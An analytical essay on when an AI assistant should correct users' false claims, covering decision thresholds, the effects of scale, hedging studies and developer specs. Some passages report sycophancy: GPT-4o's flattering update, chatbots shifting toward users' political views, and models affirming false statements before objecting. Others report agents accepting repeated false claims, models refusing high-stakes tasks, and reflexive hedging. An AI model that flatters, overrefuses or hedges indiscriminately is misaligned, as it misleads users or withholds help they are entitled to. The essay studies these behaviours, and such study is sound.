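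Plausibility did affect GPT-4o. It rejected 94% of the false claims about unlikely activities, such as karaoke, but only 74% of those about likely ones, such as speeches. A model should be less sure that a plausible claim is false, so part of this gap is reasonable. But users are also more likely to make plausible errors, and less likely to notice them.

A newer experiment by Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, does vary the stakes. They selected 86 exam questions in health, economics and psychology that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, could all answer reliably. They then generated documents that supported a wrong answer and gave them to the models as material for a task. In the low-stakes version the user might be updating a personal blog, and in the high-stakes version drafting an official leaflet that readers would trust and act on.

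Luo and colleagues expected a risk-sensitive model to comply less and point out the error more often when the stakes were higher, when the document looked more authoritative, and when the subject was health rather than economics. None of the five models fitted this pattern in every comparison, though GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B came closest. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others. GPT-5.4 usually did the task, but when it did, it corrected the claim more often than any other model.

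The threshold formula doesn't clearly imply that a model should flag more errors in the leaflet than in the blog. A missed error in the leaflet would mislead more readers, but so would a wrong "correction" of a true statement. If both harms grow together, the threshold falls only slightly. Since the models knew the right answers, their confidence should usually have been above the threshold for the blog too. A model that flagged every error in both versions would show no sensitivity to the stakes, but it would serve users better than one that flagged errors only in the leaflet.

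A fairer test would vary the two harms separately. It could use equally doubtful claims throughout, but make silence dangerous in some cases, as with the cold-and-flu drink, and a wrongful correction dangerous in others, as with the epilepsy tablets. A good assistant would correct the user more readily in the first group and less readily in the second. An assistant that had merely learned to be cautious about medicine would change its behaviour in the same direction in both.

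### Do you know less when more is at stake?

Philosophers disagree about whether stakes affect knowledge or only what a person should do with it. In Jason Stanley's 2005 version of the standard example, Hannah wants to deposit a cheque on a Friday, but the queue at the bank is long. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If nothing depends on the deposit, it seems natural to say that she knows the bank will be open tomorrow. If a large payment is due and her account is almost empty, many people hesitate to say that she knows, even though her memory is just as good.

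Stanley concluded that what a person knows depends partly on what is at stake for them. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defended a similar view, known as pragmatic encroachment. It rests on a link between knowing and acting. If Hannah knows that the bank will be open, she should be able to go home and come back tomorrow, and it sounds odd for her to say, "I know it's open, but I'd better check."

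The opposing view, purism, holds that knowledge depends only on things that bear on the truth, such as Hannah's evidence and the reliability of her memory. Purists find it strange that she could lose knowledge by opening a bill, or regain it when someone else pays. They think she knows in both cases or in neither, and that the bill only changes whether she should queue. They can also explain the hesitation in other ways. Jennifer Nagel, for example, has suggested that people with more to lose think harder before making up their minds, so we expect Hannah to be less settled in her belief. David Rose and colleagues put such cases to people in many countries in a 2019 study, and found that the stakes made little or no difference to whether participants said that someone knew.

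The dispute seems to matter for corrections because of a common rule that you should assert only what you know. If high stakes make knowledge harder to get, the rule appears to require the assistant to be more confident before it mentions the cold-and-flu drink, whereas the calculation implies that it can be less confident.

But pragmatic encroachment doesn't have that result, because on this view the evidence needed to know a claim depends on how much harm relying on it would do if it were false. Relying on "she is taking too much" leads to a warning, which does little harm if the claim is false, but relying on "her dose is safe" leads to silence, which could do a lot. So the assistant needs especially strong evidence to know the second claim. With the epilepsy tablets it is the other way round, because relying on "he no longer needs them" is the dangerous choice.

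Purists can accept the same thresholds more directly. For them, the stakes don't affect what the assistant knows, but they do affect which action is best, just as they affect whether Hannah should queue. Neither side has to let an assistant that is only 3% confident assert that the user is taking too much. The assistant can still give the conditional warning, since it knows that the tablets alone reach the daily limit.

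On either view, the assistant's probability estimate shouldn't depend on the stakes. The small models that Yamin and colleagues tested broke this rule, because their estimates changed when costs were mentioned. If an assistant raises its estimate that the drink contains paracetamol because liver damage is serious, it counts the danger twice, since the low threshold already accounts for it.

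## Whether one system talking to millions needs a higher threshold

A doctor who wrongly tells a patient to stop taking a drug harms one patient, but an assistant with the same mistaken belief may repeat it to everyone who mentions the drug. So it seems that an assistant with millions of users should be surer than a doctor before it corrects anyone.

On the simplest view, scale does not raise the threshold, because it multiplies both harms by the same number. Suppose n users make a statement that is false with probability q. Correcting them all causes an expected harm of n[(1 − q)W + k], and staying silent causes an expected harm of nqM. The n cancels, so the threshold is still (W + k) / (M + W).

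Suppose users make 100 million checkable statements a day, a figure invented for this example. Suppose also that the rough base rate of 13% applies, and that the assistant objects to 61% of false statements and 2.4% of true ones. Those were the rates at the best cut-off calculated for Gemini's fact-checking step when the two errors count equally.

| | Assistant corrects | Assistant stays silent |
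|---|---|---|
| 13 million false statements | 7.9 million | 5.1 million |
| 87 million true statements | 2.1 million | 84.9 million |

This assistant makes 7.2 million errors a day, including two million wrongful corrections, while one that never corrected anyone would make 13 million. Ignoring the fixed cost, it does less harm than the silent assistant as long as a wrongful correction is less than 3.8 times as bad as a missed one. The limit would be the same if the assistant checked only 100 statements a day.

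### Everyone who might send the same message

An assistant gives roughly the same reply to everyone who sends it the same message in the same context, so choosing a reply means choosing a policy for all of them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, makes this point about requests that a few users might misuse. It suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the message and choosing the reply that would be best across all of them.

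For corrections, this exercise clarifies what q means. The assistant can't see the packet for the cold remedy that the user drinks between her paracetamol tablets. If 600 of 1,000 people who send that message have a drink that contains paracetamol, q is 0.6 for each of the 1,000, and the policy calculation gives the same answer as the individual one. The exercise affects the wording more than the threshold, because one reply has to suit both the 600 whose drink contains paracetamol and the 400 whose drink doesn't, as "Check whether the drink contains paracetamol" does.

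Those 1,000 drinks differ, but 1,000 users who all write that the Model S launched in 2008 are either all right or all wrong. If the assistant is 80% sure that the date is false and corrects every user, there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 corrections are wrong.

### The same mistake a million times

Suppose two assistants each make a million corrections at 80% confidence. The first corrects a million unrelated claims, so about 200,000 of its corrections are wrong. The second corrects the same claim a million times, so its corrections are either all right or all wrong. The expected number of wrongful corrections is 200,000 for both, but the standard deviation is 400 for the first assistant and 400,000 for the second.

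If each wrongful correction does the same harm however many others there are, reaching more people doesn't affect the threshold. It can matter only if harm grows faster than the number of people affected, so that a million people with the same false belief do more than a million times the harm of one.

If a million users share a false belief and the assistant says nothing, a million people stay wrong. So if harm grows faster than the number of people who are wrong, that raises the harm from silence (M) as well as the harm from a wrong correction (W), and doesn't by itself justify a higher threshold. The asymmetry comes from people who never held the false belief, because silence leaves them with the right answer. Suppose 60% of people answer A, 40% answer B, and the assistant thinks B is right. If it is mistaken and talks everyone out of A, nobody is left with the right answer. If it stays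 silent, at least 40% have the right answer, whether that is A or B.

To put a number on this, let the harm grow with the square of the share of people who are wrong. Assume also that the two errors are otherwise equally bad, that k = 0 and that users accept every correction. The expected harms are then:

- correcting: (1 − q) × 1²
- silence: q × 0.6² + (1 − q) × 0.4²

Correcting is better only when q is above 0.7. If harm were simply proportional to the number of people, the threshold would be 0.5.

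In general, if a share a of people hold the belief that the assistant would correct, the threshold under these assumptions is 1 − a/2. It is 0.5 for a myth that everybody believes and 0.95 for a view that 10% hold. So scale would give the assistant no reason to hesitate over popular myths, but a strong reason to be careful before it talks a small minority out of its view. (This doesn't protect every minority. An assistant can be far more than 95% sure that the Earth isn't flat.)

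The square is arbitrary, though, and it seems wrong for most facts. If everyone came to believe that the Model S launched in 2008, Tesla's records would still give the right date, and the next person to look would find it. Harm accelerates only if an error becomes harder to discover as more people believe it.

### How a shared error could hide itself

A single assistant advising millions of people can make its own mistakes harder to detect, because fewer people are left doing things differently. The idea for the trial of feeding peanuts to babies came from comparing Israel and Britain, where parents fed their babies differently. If one assistant had persuaded parents in both countries to wait until age three before giving peanuts, researchers would have had no difference to notice.

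*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) models this problem. People choose one after another between two options with unknown success rates, and each picks whichever has the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, an unlucky start can make the better option look worse, so nobody tries it again. If people belong to separate groups that see only their own records, it is more likely that at least one group keeps using the better option. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough run, the population with one shared record is more likely to misjudge which option is better.

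They also list reasons why this may not happen in practice. The experiments continue if even a small share of people like taking risks, or if some ignore the recommendation. Plenty of people seem likely to ignore an assistant's corrections, since short corrections often fail to persuade.

People who repeat an error from the same source can also appear to agree independently. Suppose someone with no view of their own hears the same date from three friends, each of whom is right about 87% of such claims. If the friends learned it separately, the odds that they are right are about 300 to 1. If all three got it from one assistant that is right 95% of the time, the odds are only 19 to 1, but a listener who doesn't know about the assistant will still put them at about 300 to 1.

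AI agents are vulnerable to this kind of repetition. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents arranged meetings on shared message boards while some falsely claimed that a participant was away all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked the agent again with parts of the conversation removed.

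| What the researchers removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% |
| The single most important message | 50% |
| The repeated false claims | 2% |

Deleting one message barely helped because the other copies remained. People may be less easily fooled than these agents, but they carry what a chatbot tells them into later conversations. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that using an opinionated chatbot to prepare for an online discussion could affect how willing people were to change their minds during it.

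### A second opinion from another model

A user who doubts a correction might ask a different company's assistant, but this helps less if the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate across models, especially among larger models and those from the same company. Asking the same model again is no better. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three copies of one model discussed a question, and their conclusion was no more accurate than the average of their separate answers.

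In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives for human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single oracle with some noise.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The study measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so any surprising event pushes everyone's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway, since some questions are hard. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026)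 presents five lines of evidence against another well-known claim, that 25 models' metaphors about time fell into just two clusters.

So a second assistant's agreement is worth something, but less than a second independent source's. Tesla's own announcement would be better than either.

### Errors that return through training

If users repeat a wrongful correction online, the next version of the model may learn it from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows when such a loop would trap everyone in a false belief. In the paper's model, users keep gathering their own evidence about a quantity but also listen to an AI that learns from what they all believe. Each user treats the AI's view as independent, although it partly reflects the user's own.

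Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives the AI's. With N − 1 users, the group reaches the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

and settles on something false if the product is greater than 1. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause the failure.

If the AI gave each user a fixed weight, the product would grow with the number of users, and scale would be dangerous. But an AI that learns from 100 million people presumably gives each of them far less weight than one that learns from 100. If its weights for all users add up to 1, then λ₁ is 1 / (N − 1), and the condition for failure becomes λ₂ > 1. The group then goes wrong only if users trust the AI more than themselves, however many users there are. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to scale down their trust as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other outside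 sources counteract the feedback loop.

They also looked for signs of the loop in about 840,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. At each of the three model updates they could examine, the range of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages took a downward turn. But over the year, the range narrowed among GPT-4 users and widened among GPT-3.5 users. They call the evidence preliminary. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't show that users share a false belief.

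The loop might still eliminate unusual views. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) notes that training models on model-generated text can make them lose the rare parts of the original data. A correct minority view would be among those rare parts.

### Are opinions becoming more alike?

AI seems to make people's writing more uniform. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

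The same team's editing test doesn't have this problem. They gave three companies' models 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, along with an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had changed the essays in many directions, while the models moved them all in roughly the same direction. This shows that the texts converge, but not that the writers' beliefs do.

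Studies of the information chatbots give have had mixed results. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports on an analysis of 27 systems, whose answers now draw on a wider range of claims than they did three years ago. But even the most diverse system trailed a web search by nearly 19%.

Two simulations of political conversations had different results. Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that all the main chatbots nudged people away from extreme positions; Hvylya explains that these people were simulated and discussed 61 topics. *AI Pandering* (2026) also used simulated people, and found that ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's starting view in 60–90% of conversations. The two chatbots also expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts, depending on the user's apparent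 politics. If chatbots adapt to real users in this way, a system with millions of users tells them different things, and its errors are less uniform than assumed in the argument about scale.

Spiro's study has the advantage of using real people. It tested whether the crowd's forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions, all open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, moved towards the models' forecasts. They did, but no more than one would expect from forecasters learning the truth. This is weak evidence of no influence, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it took its "after" forecasts from early 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long. Metaculus forecasters are also much more skilled than most users.

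Successful corrections also make people agree about facts, so agreement isn't bad in itself. W would rise with evidence that people are converging on falsehoods that then become harder to detect, but nobody seems to have found such evidence outside simulations.

### Silence repeats itself too

An assistant can also miss the same error a million times. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that, in several languages, models object less to a claim when the user attributes it to a textbook rather than a friend. If a popular textbook gives a wrong date, an assistant with this tendency may leave the error uncorrected for every student who cites the book.

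Models may also share their users' mistakes. In Spiro's data, human forecasters before ChatGPT seemed to err on much the same subjects as the models did, though with only five subjects this could be a coincidence. When a model shares a mistake with its users, it fails to correct them, and it again repeats that failure with everyone who makes the mistake.

Missed corrections can go unnoticed for the same reasons as wrongful ones. When DeepSeek-V3.2 repeats the wrong launch date, 2008, in many literature reviews, the reviews appear to confirm each other, and a later model may learn the date from them. But staying silent doesn't talk people out of correct beliefs, so the loss of dissenters is the clearest case of a harm that scale adds mainly to W.

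### Fixing a mistake once

A single correction may be enough to fix a model's mistake, while a million people who misremember the same thing each need correcting. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find and remove if all the firms use one algorithm than if it results from many algorithms interacting.

How much this reduces W depends on how fast the developer acts. If 10,000 users a day mention a fact that the model has wrong and the fix takes five days, 50,000 people get a wrongful correction, and the fix doesn't reach them unless they ask again. But wrongful corrections tend to get noticed, while users don't complain that an assistant failed to mention a mistake they don't know they made. A user who knows the right answer may complain about a wrongful correction, and a journalist may write about it, as happened when ChatGPT denied that the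 United States had captured Maduro.

Large volumes also let a developer measure an assistant's error rates, which a single doctor can hardly do for their own. In the earlier illustration, 79% of the corrections are right, and checking a random sample of 1,000 would give that figure to within about 2.5 percentage points. If the assistant makes 10 million corrections a day, even a subject that comes up in one in 10,000 of them provides 1,000 a day to check. The developer could then find out, for example, that the assistant is reliable about cars but not about infant feeding. Missed corrections are harder to count because only about 5.6% of the statements the assistant lets pass are false, so a developer would have to check about 18,000 of them to find 1,000 errors.

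Better measurement improves the estimate of q but doesn't change the threshold. A large developer therefore has less excuse than a small one for using a high threshold to make up for poorly calibrated confidence.

### How far the threshold could move

Scale raises the threshold only if it adds proportionally more to W than to M. Starting from M = W = 10 with no fixed cost:

| What scale adds | M | W | Threshold |
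|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Half as much again to W | 10 | 15 | 0.6 |
| Half as much again to both | 15 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Half as much again to M | 15 | 10 | 0.4 |

For facts that anyone can look up, there is little reason to expect any row but the first or third. The second row is most plausible for open questions where the evidence comes from people doing different things, such as how to feed babies, bring up children or treat a bad back. An assistant that persuades every parent to follow the same routine could stop anyone from finding out that another works better. On those questions, a developer has some reason to require more confidence than an adviser with one client would need, particularly before the assistant corrects an unusual view. But increasing W by half raises the threshold only from 0.5 to 0.6.

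## Who weighs the errors, and whether voicing doubt avoids the choice

Every threshold so far depends on how bad a wrongful correction is compared with a missed one. Someone has to make that comparison, and it isn't obvious that a software company should make it for a person writing a literature review. The assistant might avoid the choice by reporting how likely the date is to be wrong and letting the user decide what to do. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether such a report does avoid it.

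### Why evidence alone can't set the threshold

In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't do their work without making value judgements. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one might be wrong.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore have decided that the evidence is strong enough.
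4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is a value judgement.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We would want much better evidence for the first, because a mistake could kill someone.

The same argument applies if we replace "accept the hypothesis" with "tell the user that the date is wrong". Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a wrongful correction and the harm of an uncorrected mistake, so a developer who chooses a neutral-sounding number is still making that judgement. An assistant that never corrects anyone behaves as if wrongful corrections were infinitely worse than uncorrected mistakes, or as if every correction did more harm than the mistake it pointed out.

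Rudner concludes only that values help decide how much evidence is enough. They don't affect which claim the evidence supports.

In 2000 Heather Douglas argued that value judgements also enter research before scientists reach their final conclusion. Her main example was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products, cause cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling a borderline slide malignant risks needless regulation, while calling it benign risks leaving people exposed to something dangerous.

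Assistants face borderline cases too. Suppose a user writes that the Model S "came out" in 2009. Tesla had shown a prototype by then but didn't start selling the car until 2012. If the assistant counts the claim as false, it will sometimes be pedantic, but if it doesn't, some readers will think people were driving the car in 2009. The assistant has to decide whether such a claim counts as false before it can estimate the probability that the user is wrong.

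### Leaving the decision to the user

Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first step in 1956. He thought scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses, but should report how probable each one is and leave it to other people to act. One of his reasons was that no single standard of acceptance suits everyone who might act on a hypothesis. Someone who plans to give a batch of polio vaccine to children needs to be surer that it contains no live virus than someone who plans to give it to animals.

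An assistant is in a similar position, because it often can't tell whether a date is going into a thesis or a message to a friend, though the user can. Saying "There's about an 80% chance that this date is wrong" lets someone writing a thesis check the date and someone messaging a friend ignore the warning.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8. That hypothesis could also be mistaken, so the scientist must again decide that the evidence is good enough. Defenders of Jeffrey can answer that being 80% sure of something is just a degree of confidence, not a further belief about a number.

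That answer seems right for a person's own degree of belief, but an assistant's number comes from a procedure that someone chose. Different procedures can give different numbers, and whoever picks one has decided that its numbers are reliable enough for users to act on.

Choosing how to word a doubt raises the same problem. Katie Steele pointed out in 2012 that scientific advisers usually have to fit their estimates into coarse categories such as "likely" and "very likely". An estimate near the boundary between two categories could go in either one, and the choice may depend on which misunderstanding would be worse. An assistant also chooses a category when it writes "that date looks early".

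A bigger difficulty is that Jeffrey's scientist reports probabilities to people who want them, and the assistant's user may not. A user's message might contain 20 checkable claims. If reading each probability took half a minute, the full list would take 10 minutes, as much time as the wrong launch date wasted in the running example. So the assistant has to choose which probabilities to mention, which requires a threshold.

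An ideal user, who drops every false belief and keeps every true one on hearing a probability, shows how much of the choice Jeffrey's approach removes. By the earlier formula, a flag is better than silence when the probability of error exceeds (bW + f) / (aM + bW), where a and b are the shares of false and true beliefs that the flag changes and f is the time it takes to read. For the ideal user, a = 1 and b = 0, so the threshold is f / M. If the flag takes half a minute to read and the error would waste 10 minutes, the threshold is 0.05.

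W no longer appears, so Jeffrey is partly right. With a user like this, the assistant doesn't need to know how bad a wrongful correction would be, but it still has to compare the harm of the error with the nuisance of the remark. With real users, W matters again as soon as some of them give up true beliefs because the assistant expressed doubt, and M matters more if they don't take in the doubt.

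### What people take from a hedge

In October 2026, *Pushback in a Haystack* reported a test of how well people notice the objections in models' replies. The researchers first made false statements by filling in exam questions with wrong answers. They then sent the statements to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student wanted search terms or a professor wanted academic papers on the subject, so any objection would be unprompted.

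The researchers then labelled the phrases in each reply that were relevant to the statement. "Is false" counted as explicit refutation, and "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" as indirect pushback. They also labelled praise and agreement.

The models objected in some way in 65.3% of their replies to students and professors. Typically, fewer than half of those replies included an explicit refutation. In 29.4% of all replies, the model both affirmed the statement and objected to it, usually affirming it first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did both in 60.1% of its replies.

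Models tended to object less directly when a statement came from a source that sounded more authoritative, and they refuted students outright more often than professors. A professor is more likely to be right about their own subject, so a model has some reason to be less sure. But these statements were wrong answers to exam questions, and a professor who believes one needs the correction as much as a student does. A model that is less confident can say so and still state its objection clearly.

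The researchers recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese to see how readers responded to these replies. For each of five false statements, participants rated how accurate it was, read a model's reply to a student who had asked for search terms, and rated the statement again. The researchers told them that the study was about the quality of the search terms, so they had no special reason to look for corrections.

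The researchers randomly assigned participants to read replies with explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. The table gives the share of post-reading ratings that marked the false statement as somewhat or very inaccurate.

| | After indirect pushback | After explicit refutation |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 28.7% | 46.7% |
| German speakers | 28.6% | 43.8% |

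In both languages, only explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. Even then, participants didn't rate the statement inaccurate more than half the time. Length is a likely reason, since replies to these requests averaged 46.7 lines and the objections took up two or three of them. The study used replies in which the relevant phrases began in the first fifth, so objections that come later may be less effective.

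The Chinese speakers' ratings, by contrast, changed significantly only after replies that affirmed the statement and then objected indirectly. Perhaps Chinese readers recognise a polite disagreement that English readers miss. If so, an assistant that used blunt English phrasing everywhere would serve Chinese readers badly.

The result could also be a fluke. Only about 25 people per language saw each type of reply, and the statements and replies differed between languages. The Chinese speakers were also better educated. Designing a Chinese assistant around this result would be premature, but it is a reason to test wording separately in each language.

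The study isn't a clean test of Jeffrey's proposal, because nobody received a probability. The hedges may have reflected politeness rather than doubt, in which case they understated the models' confidence that a statement was false. The replies also differed in the amount of pushback, not just its wording. Those with explicit refutation contained several refuting phrases, while those with indirect pushback had at most two lines of it.

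It does suggest that vague language conveys probability poorly. A listener who hears "possibly" has to guess whether the speaker is unsure or being tactful. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert found in 2006 that people took "possibly" to mean a higher probability when a doctor used it about a more serious condition, because they thought the doctor was being tactful. Users of an assistant have to make the same guess, and those in this study often seem to have guessed wrong or missed the hedge.

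### A weaker flag

The doubt flag in the earlier example removed 60% of false beliefs, which looks optimistic for a hedge in the middle of a long reply. Suppose that it removes only 20% and that nothing else changes. It still dislodges 10% of true beliefs and takes half a minute to read, with M = 10, W = 30 and k = 1. The expected harm of flagging is then

0.8 × 10q + 0.1 × 30(1 − q) + 0.5 = 5q + 3.5.

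Silence has an expected harm of 10q, so the flag is better when q is above 0.70. An outright correction has an expected harm of 31 − 30q and is better than the flag when q is above about 0.79. The flag is therefore the best choice only between 0.70 and about 0.79, whereas the stronger flag was best from 0.39 to 0.89. Even at its most useful point, the flag saves less than half a minute compared with the next best choice, while the stronger flag saved about three and a half minutes.

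| Flag | Better than silence above | Worse than outright correction above |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 60% of false beliefs and 10% of true ones | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Removes 20% of false beliefs and 10% of true ones | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Removes 20% of false beliefs and 3% of true ones | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| As in the first row, but with W = 10 | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The second row may be too pessimistic. If people overlook a hedge when they are wrong, they probably also overlook it when they are right, which makes the third row more plausible. We can't check this with the study's data, because participants saw only false statements. Tests of doubt flags, like tests of corrections, need to include true statements as well.

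The last row is relevant to Rudner's argument because both limits fall when a wrongful correction does 10 minutes of harm instead of 30. A developer has to weigh the two errors to decide when the assistant should speak, even if it never flags doubts. If it does flag them, the same judgement sets two limits, and the developer also needs to know how users respond to a hedge.

Flags lose their value if an assistant uses them indiscriminately. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic constantly hedge or disagree slightly, with little relation to whether the claim is true. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 calls a literal claim wrong but a weaker version plausible. This is one user's impression, without any counts.

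Suppose 13% of claims are false, the rough base rate, and an assistant flags 80% of those. If it also flags 10% of true claims, a flagged claim has a 54% chance of being false, which makes it worth checking. If it instead flags 60% of true claims, the chance is only 17%, barely above the base rate, and a sensible user would stop reading the flags.

A better flag would name the claim, give the alternative and admit the doubt: "I think the Model S launched in 2012, not 2008, but I'm not certain. Tesla's own announcement would settle it." This is as easy to notice as a flat correction, and it tells a user who was right where to check. The study included no replies of this kind, so how well they work is unknown.

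To get clearer objections, the researchers tried simply starting the model's reply with "Wait a minute". This often made models object more and affirm less, but some of the extra objections were to true statements, so the effect was partly just a greater general tendency to object.

### Users, companies or regulators

If voicing doubt doesn't remove the value judgement, someone still has to make it. Almost any choice of who makes it is open to the objection of paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own good. This objection has less force against corrections than against refusals, because a user who hears that a date is wrong can still use it. John Stuart Mill, a strong opponent of paternalism, thought that others should warn a person about to cross an unsafe bridge, but not stop them, if harm is possible but not certain. A correction is a warning in this sense, though it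 takes up the user's time.

Users have the best claim to decide how much each kind of error matters, since they bear most of the harm and know what the task is for. An assistant could ask how many correct corrections would make up for one mistaken one, or offer a simpler choice between "point out anything you notice" and "only if it matters". It can also learn users' preferences from what they write. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company responded to its flattering 2025 update partly by giving users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

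But people choose such a setting with particular annoyances in mind. The user who takes paracetamol with a cold-and-flu drink may have set the assistant to correct her less because she was tired of remarks about her commas. She almost certainly wasn't thinking of overdoses, so withholding a warning about her liver would defeat her purposes, even though giving one would seem paternalistic after she asked for fewer interruptions.

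The assistant can respect both by raising k, not the threshold directly, because her setting shows that interruptions bother her. Suppose k goes from 1 minute to 5. For the launch date, the break-even probability rises from 0.78 to 0.88. For the drink, with M = 600 and W = 15, it stays at about 0.03. She therefore hears much less about trivial things but just as much about dangerous ones. If she writes "don't comment on my medicines", the objection is stronger, and the assistant should drop the subject once it has warned her.

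A user also can't accept a risk on other people's behalf. Someone may accept the risk of a mistake in their own notes, but the readers of an official leaflet haven't agreed to it.

Developers have to set at least the defaults, because many people never open a settings menu. They can also measure how often their models are wrong, which users can't. But they have a commercial reason to please people, and GPT-4o went wrong by pleasing them too much. OpenAI said afterwards it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That should help, but users rarely discover the errors an assistant let pass, even over the long term, so their satisfaction will understate the harm of missed corrections.

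Competition also does little to discourage an assistant from staying silent when it should correct a user. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gives companies that build products on its models broad latitude, trusting that those that restrict their users too much will do worse in an open market. But users have little reason to leave a product because it stays silent, though they may well abandon one that nags them.

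A company that trains an assistant decides what millions of strangers need to hear about their own beliefs, even if it trains the assistant to keep quiet. That also seems presumptuous, but the objection counts less against correcting users than against defaults they can't see or change. It does count against repeating a correction in every message, which goes beyond informing users to trying to manage them.

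A public body, such as a regulator or a panel of citizens, would have no sales to protect and could consider third parties. It might require assistants to mention a possibly dangerous drug dose even when their confidence is low. The objection is most serious here because people can switch to another company's assistant but can't easily switch regulators, and because governments have their own interest in what people believe about wars and elections.

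A public body could reduce that danger by setting how serious each error is without ruling on facts. For medicines, it could say how the harm of a missed correction compares with that of a mistaken one, and require developers to publish how often they make each error. The probability that a user is wrong would still be judged from the evidence. This wouldn't remove the danger entirely, because a government that declared missed corrections about elections catastrophic would push the threshold so low that assistants objected to many true claims. It seems safest to limit public rules to physical dangers, where people mostly agree about the harm, and leave ordinary facts to users and defaults.

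Whoever sets the confidence thresholds could also use them for other ends. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, worries that anyone with access to a system's highest-level rules could turn it towards any objective they wanted. They could bias corrections without making the assistant lie, for example by having it correct one party's mistakes at 60% confidence and the other's at 95%. Publishing the thresholds, or at least the error rates by topic, would make this easier to catch.

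### What OpenAI and Anthropic have decided

Neither company has published a threshold, but both have made choices that push it up or down.

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, leaned towards restraint. Its defaults included "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and "Express uncertainty", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In OpenAI's own example, when a user said that the Earth was flat, the assistant was to mention the scientific consensus but not argue the point. If the user insisted, it was to reply that it wasn't there to persuade them.

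By 2025 OpenAI's Spec went further, treating deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a kind of lying. This makes silence about a known error much harder to justify. The technology site TechYes summarises the aim as politely correcting someone who makes a false statement while asking a question. OpenAI also told its models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to help them make their own best decisions. Together these rules favour stating the fact once without pressing the point.

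The rule on omission is little help in doubtful cases, though. An assistant that keeps quiet when it is 99% sure the date is wrong is withholding something, but if it is only 70% sure, it may not know anything to withhold. The word "materially" exempts trivial errors but doesn't specify how sure the assistant must be for the rule to apply.

Users can override much of this. OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority, and its rules on honesty and objectivity are user-level defaults, which a user can set aside with an explicit request. Guidelines, the weakest kind of instruction, can be overridden by hints from context. But OpenAI says personalisation in its own products should never override anything stronger than a guideline. Read literally, these rules would let the assistant comply if a user typed "don't correct my dates", but wouldn't let a "fewer corrections" switch in ChatGPT excuse a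 misleading silence. OpenAI also commits to giving ChatGPT users easy access to safety-critical information, which would presumably cover the cold-and-flu drink.

In March 2026 OpenAI said it doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a reasonable worry about instructions, but Rudner's argument applies to the defaults. OpenAI has to decide what its models do when they have no instruction, and it can't do that without some view of which errors are worse for users.

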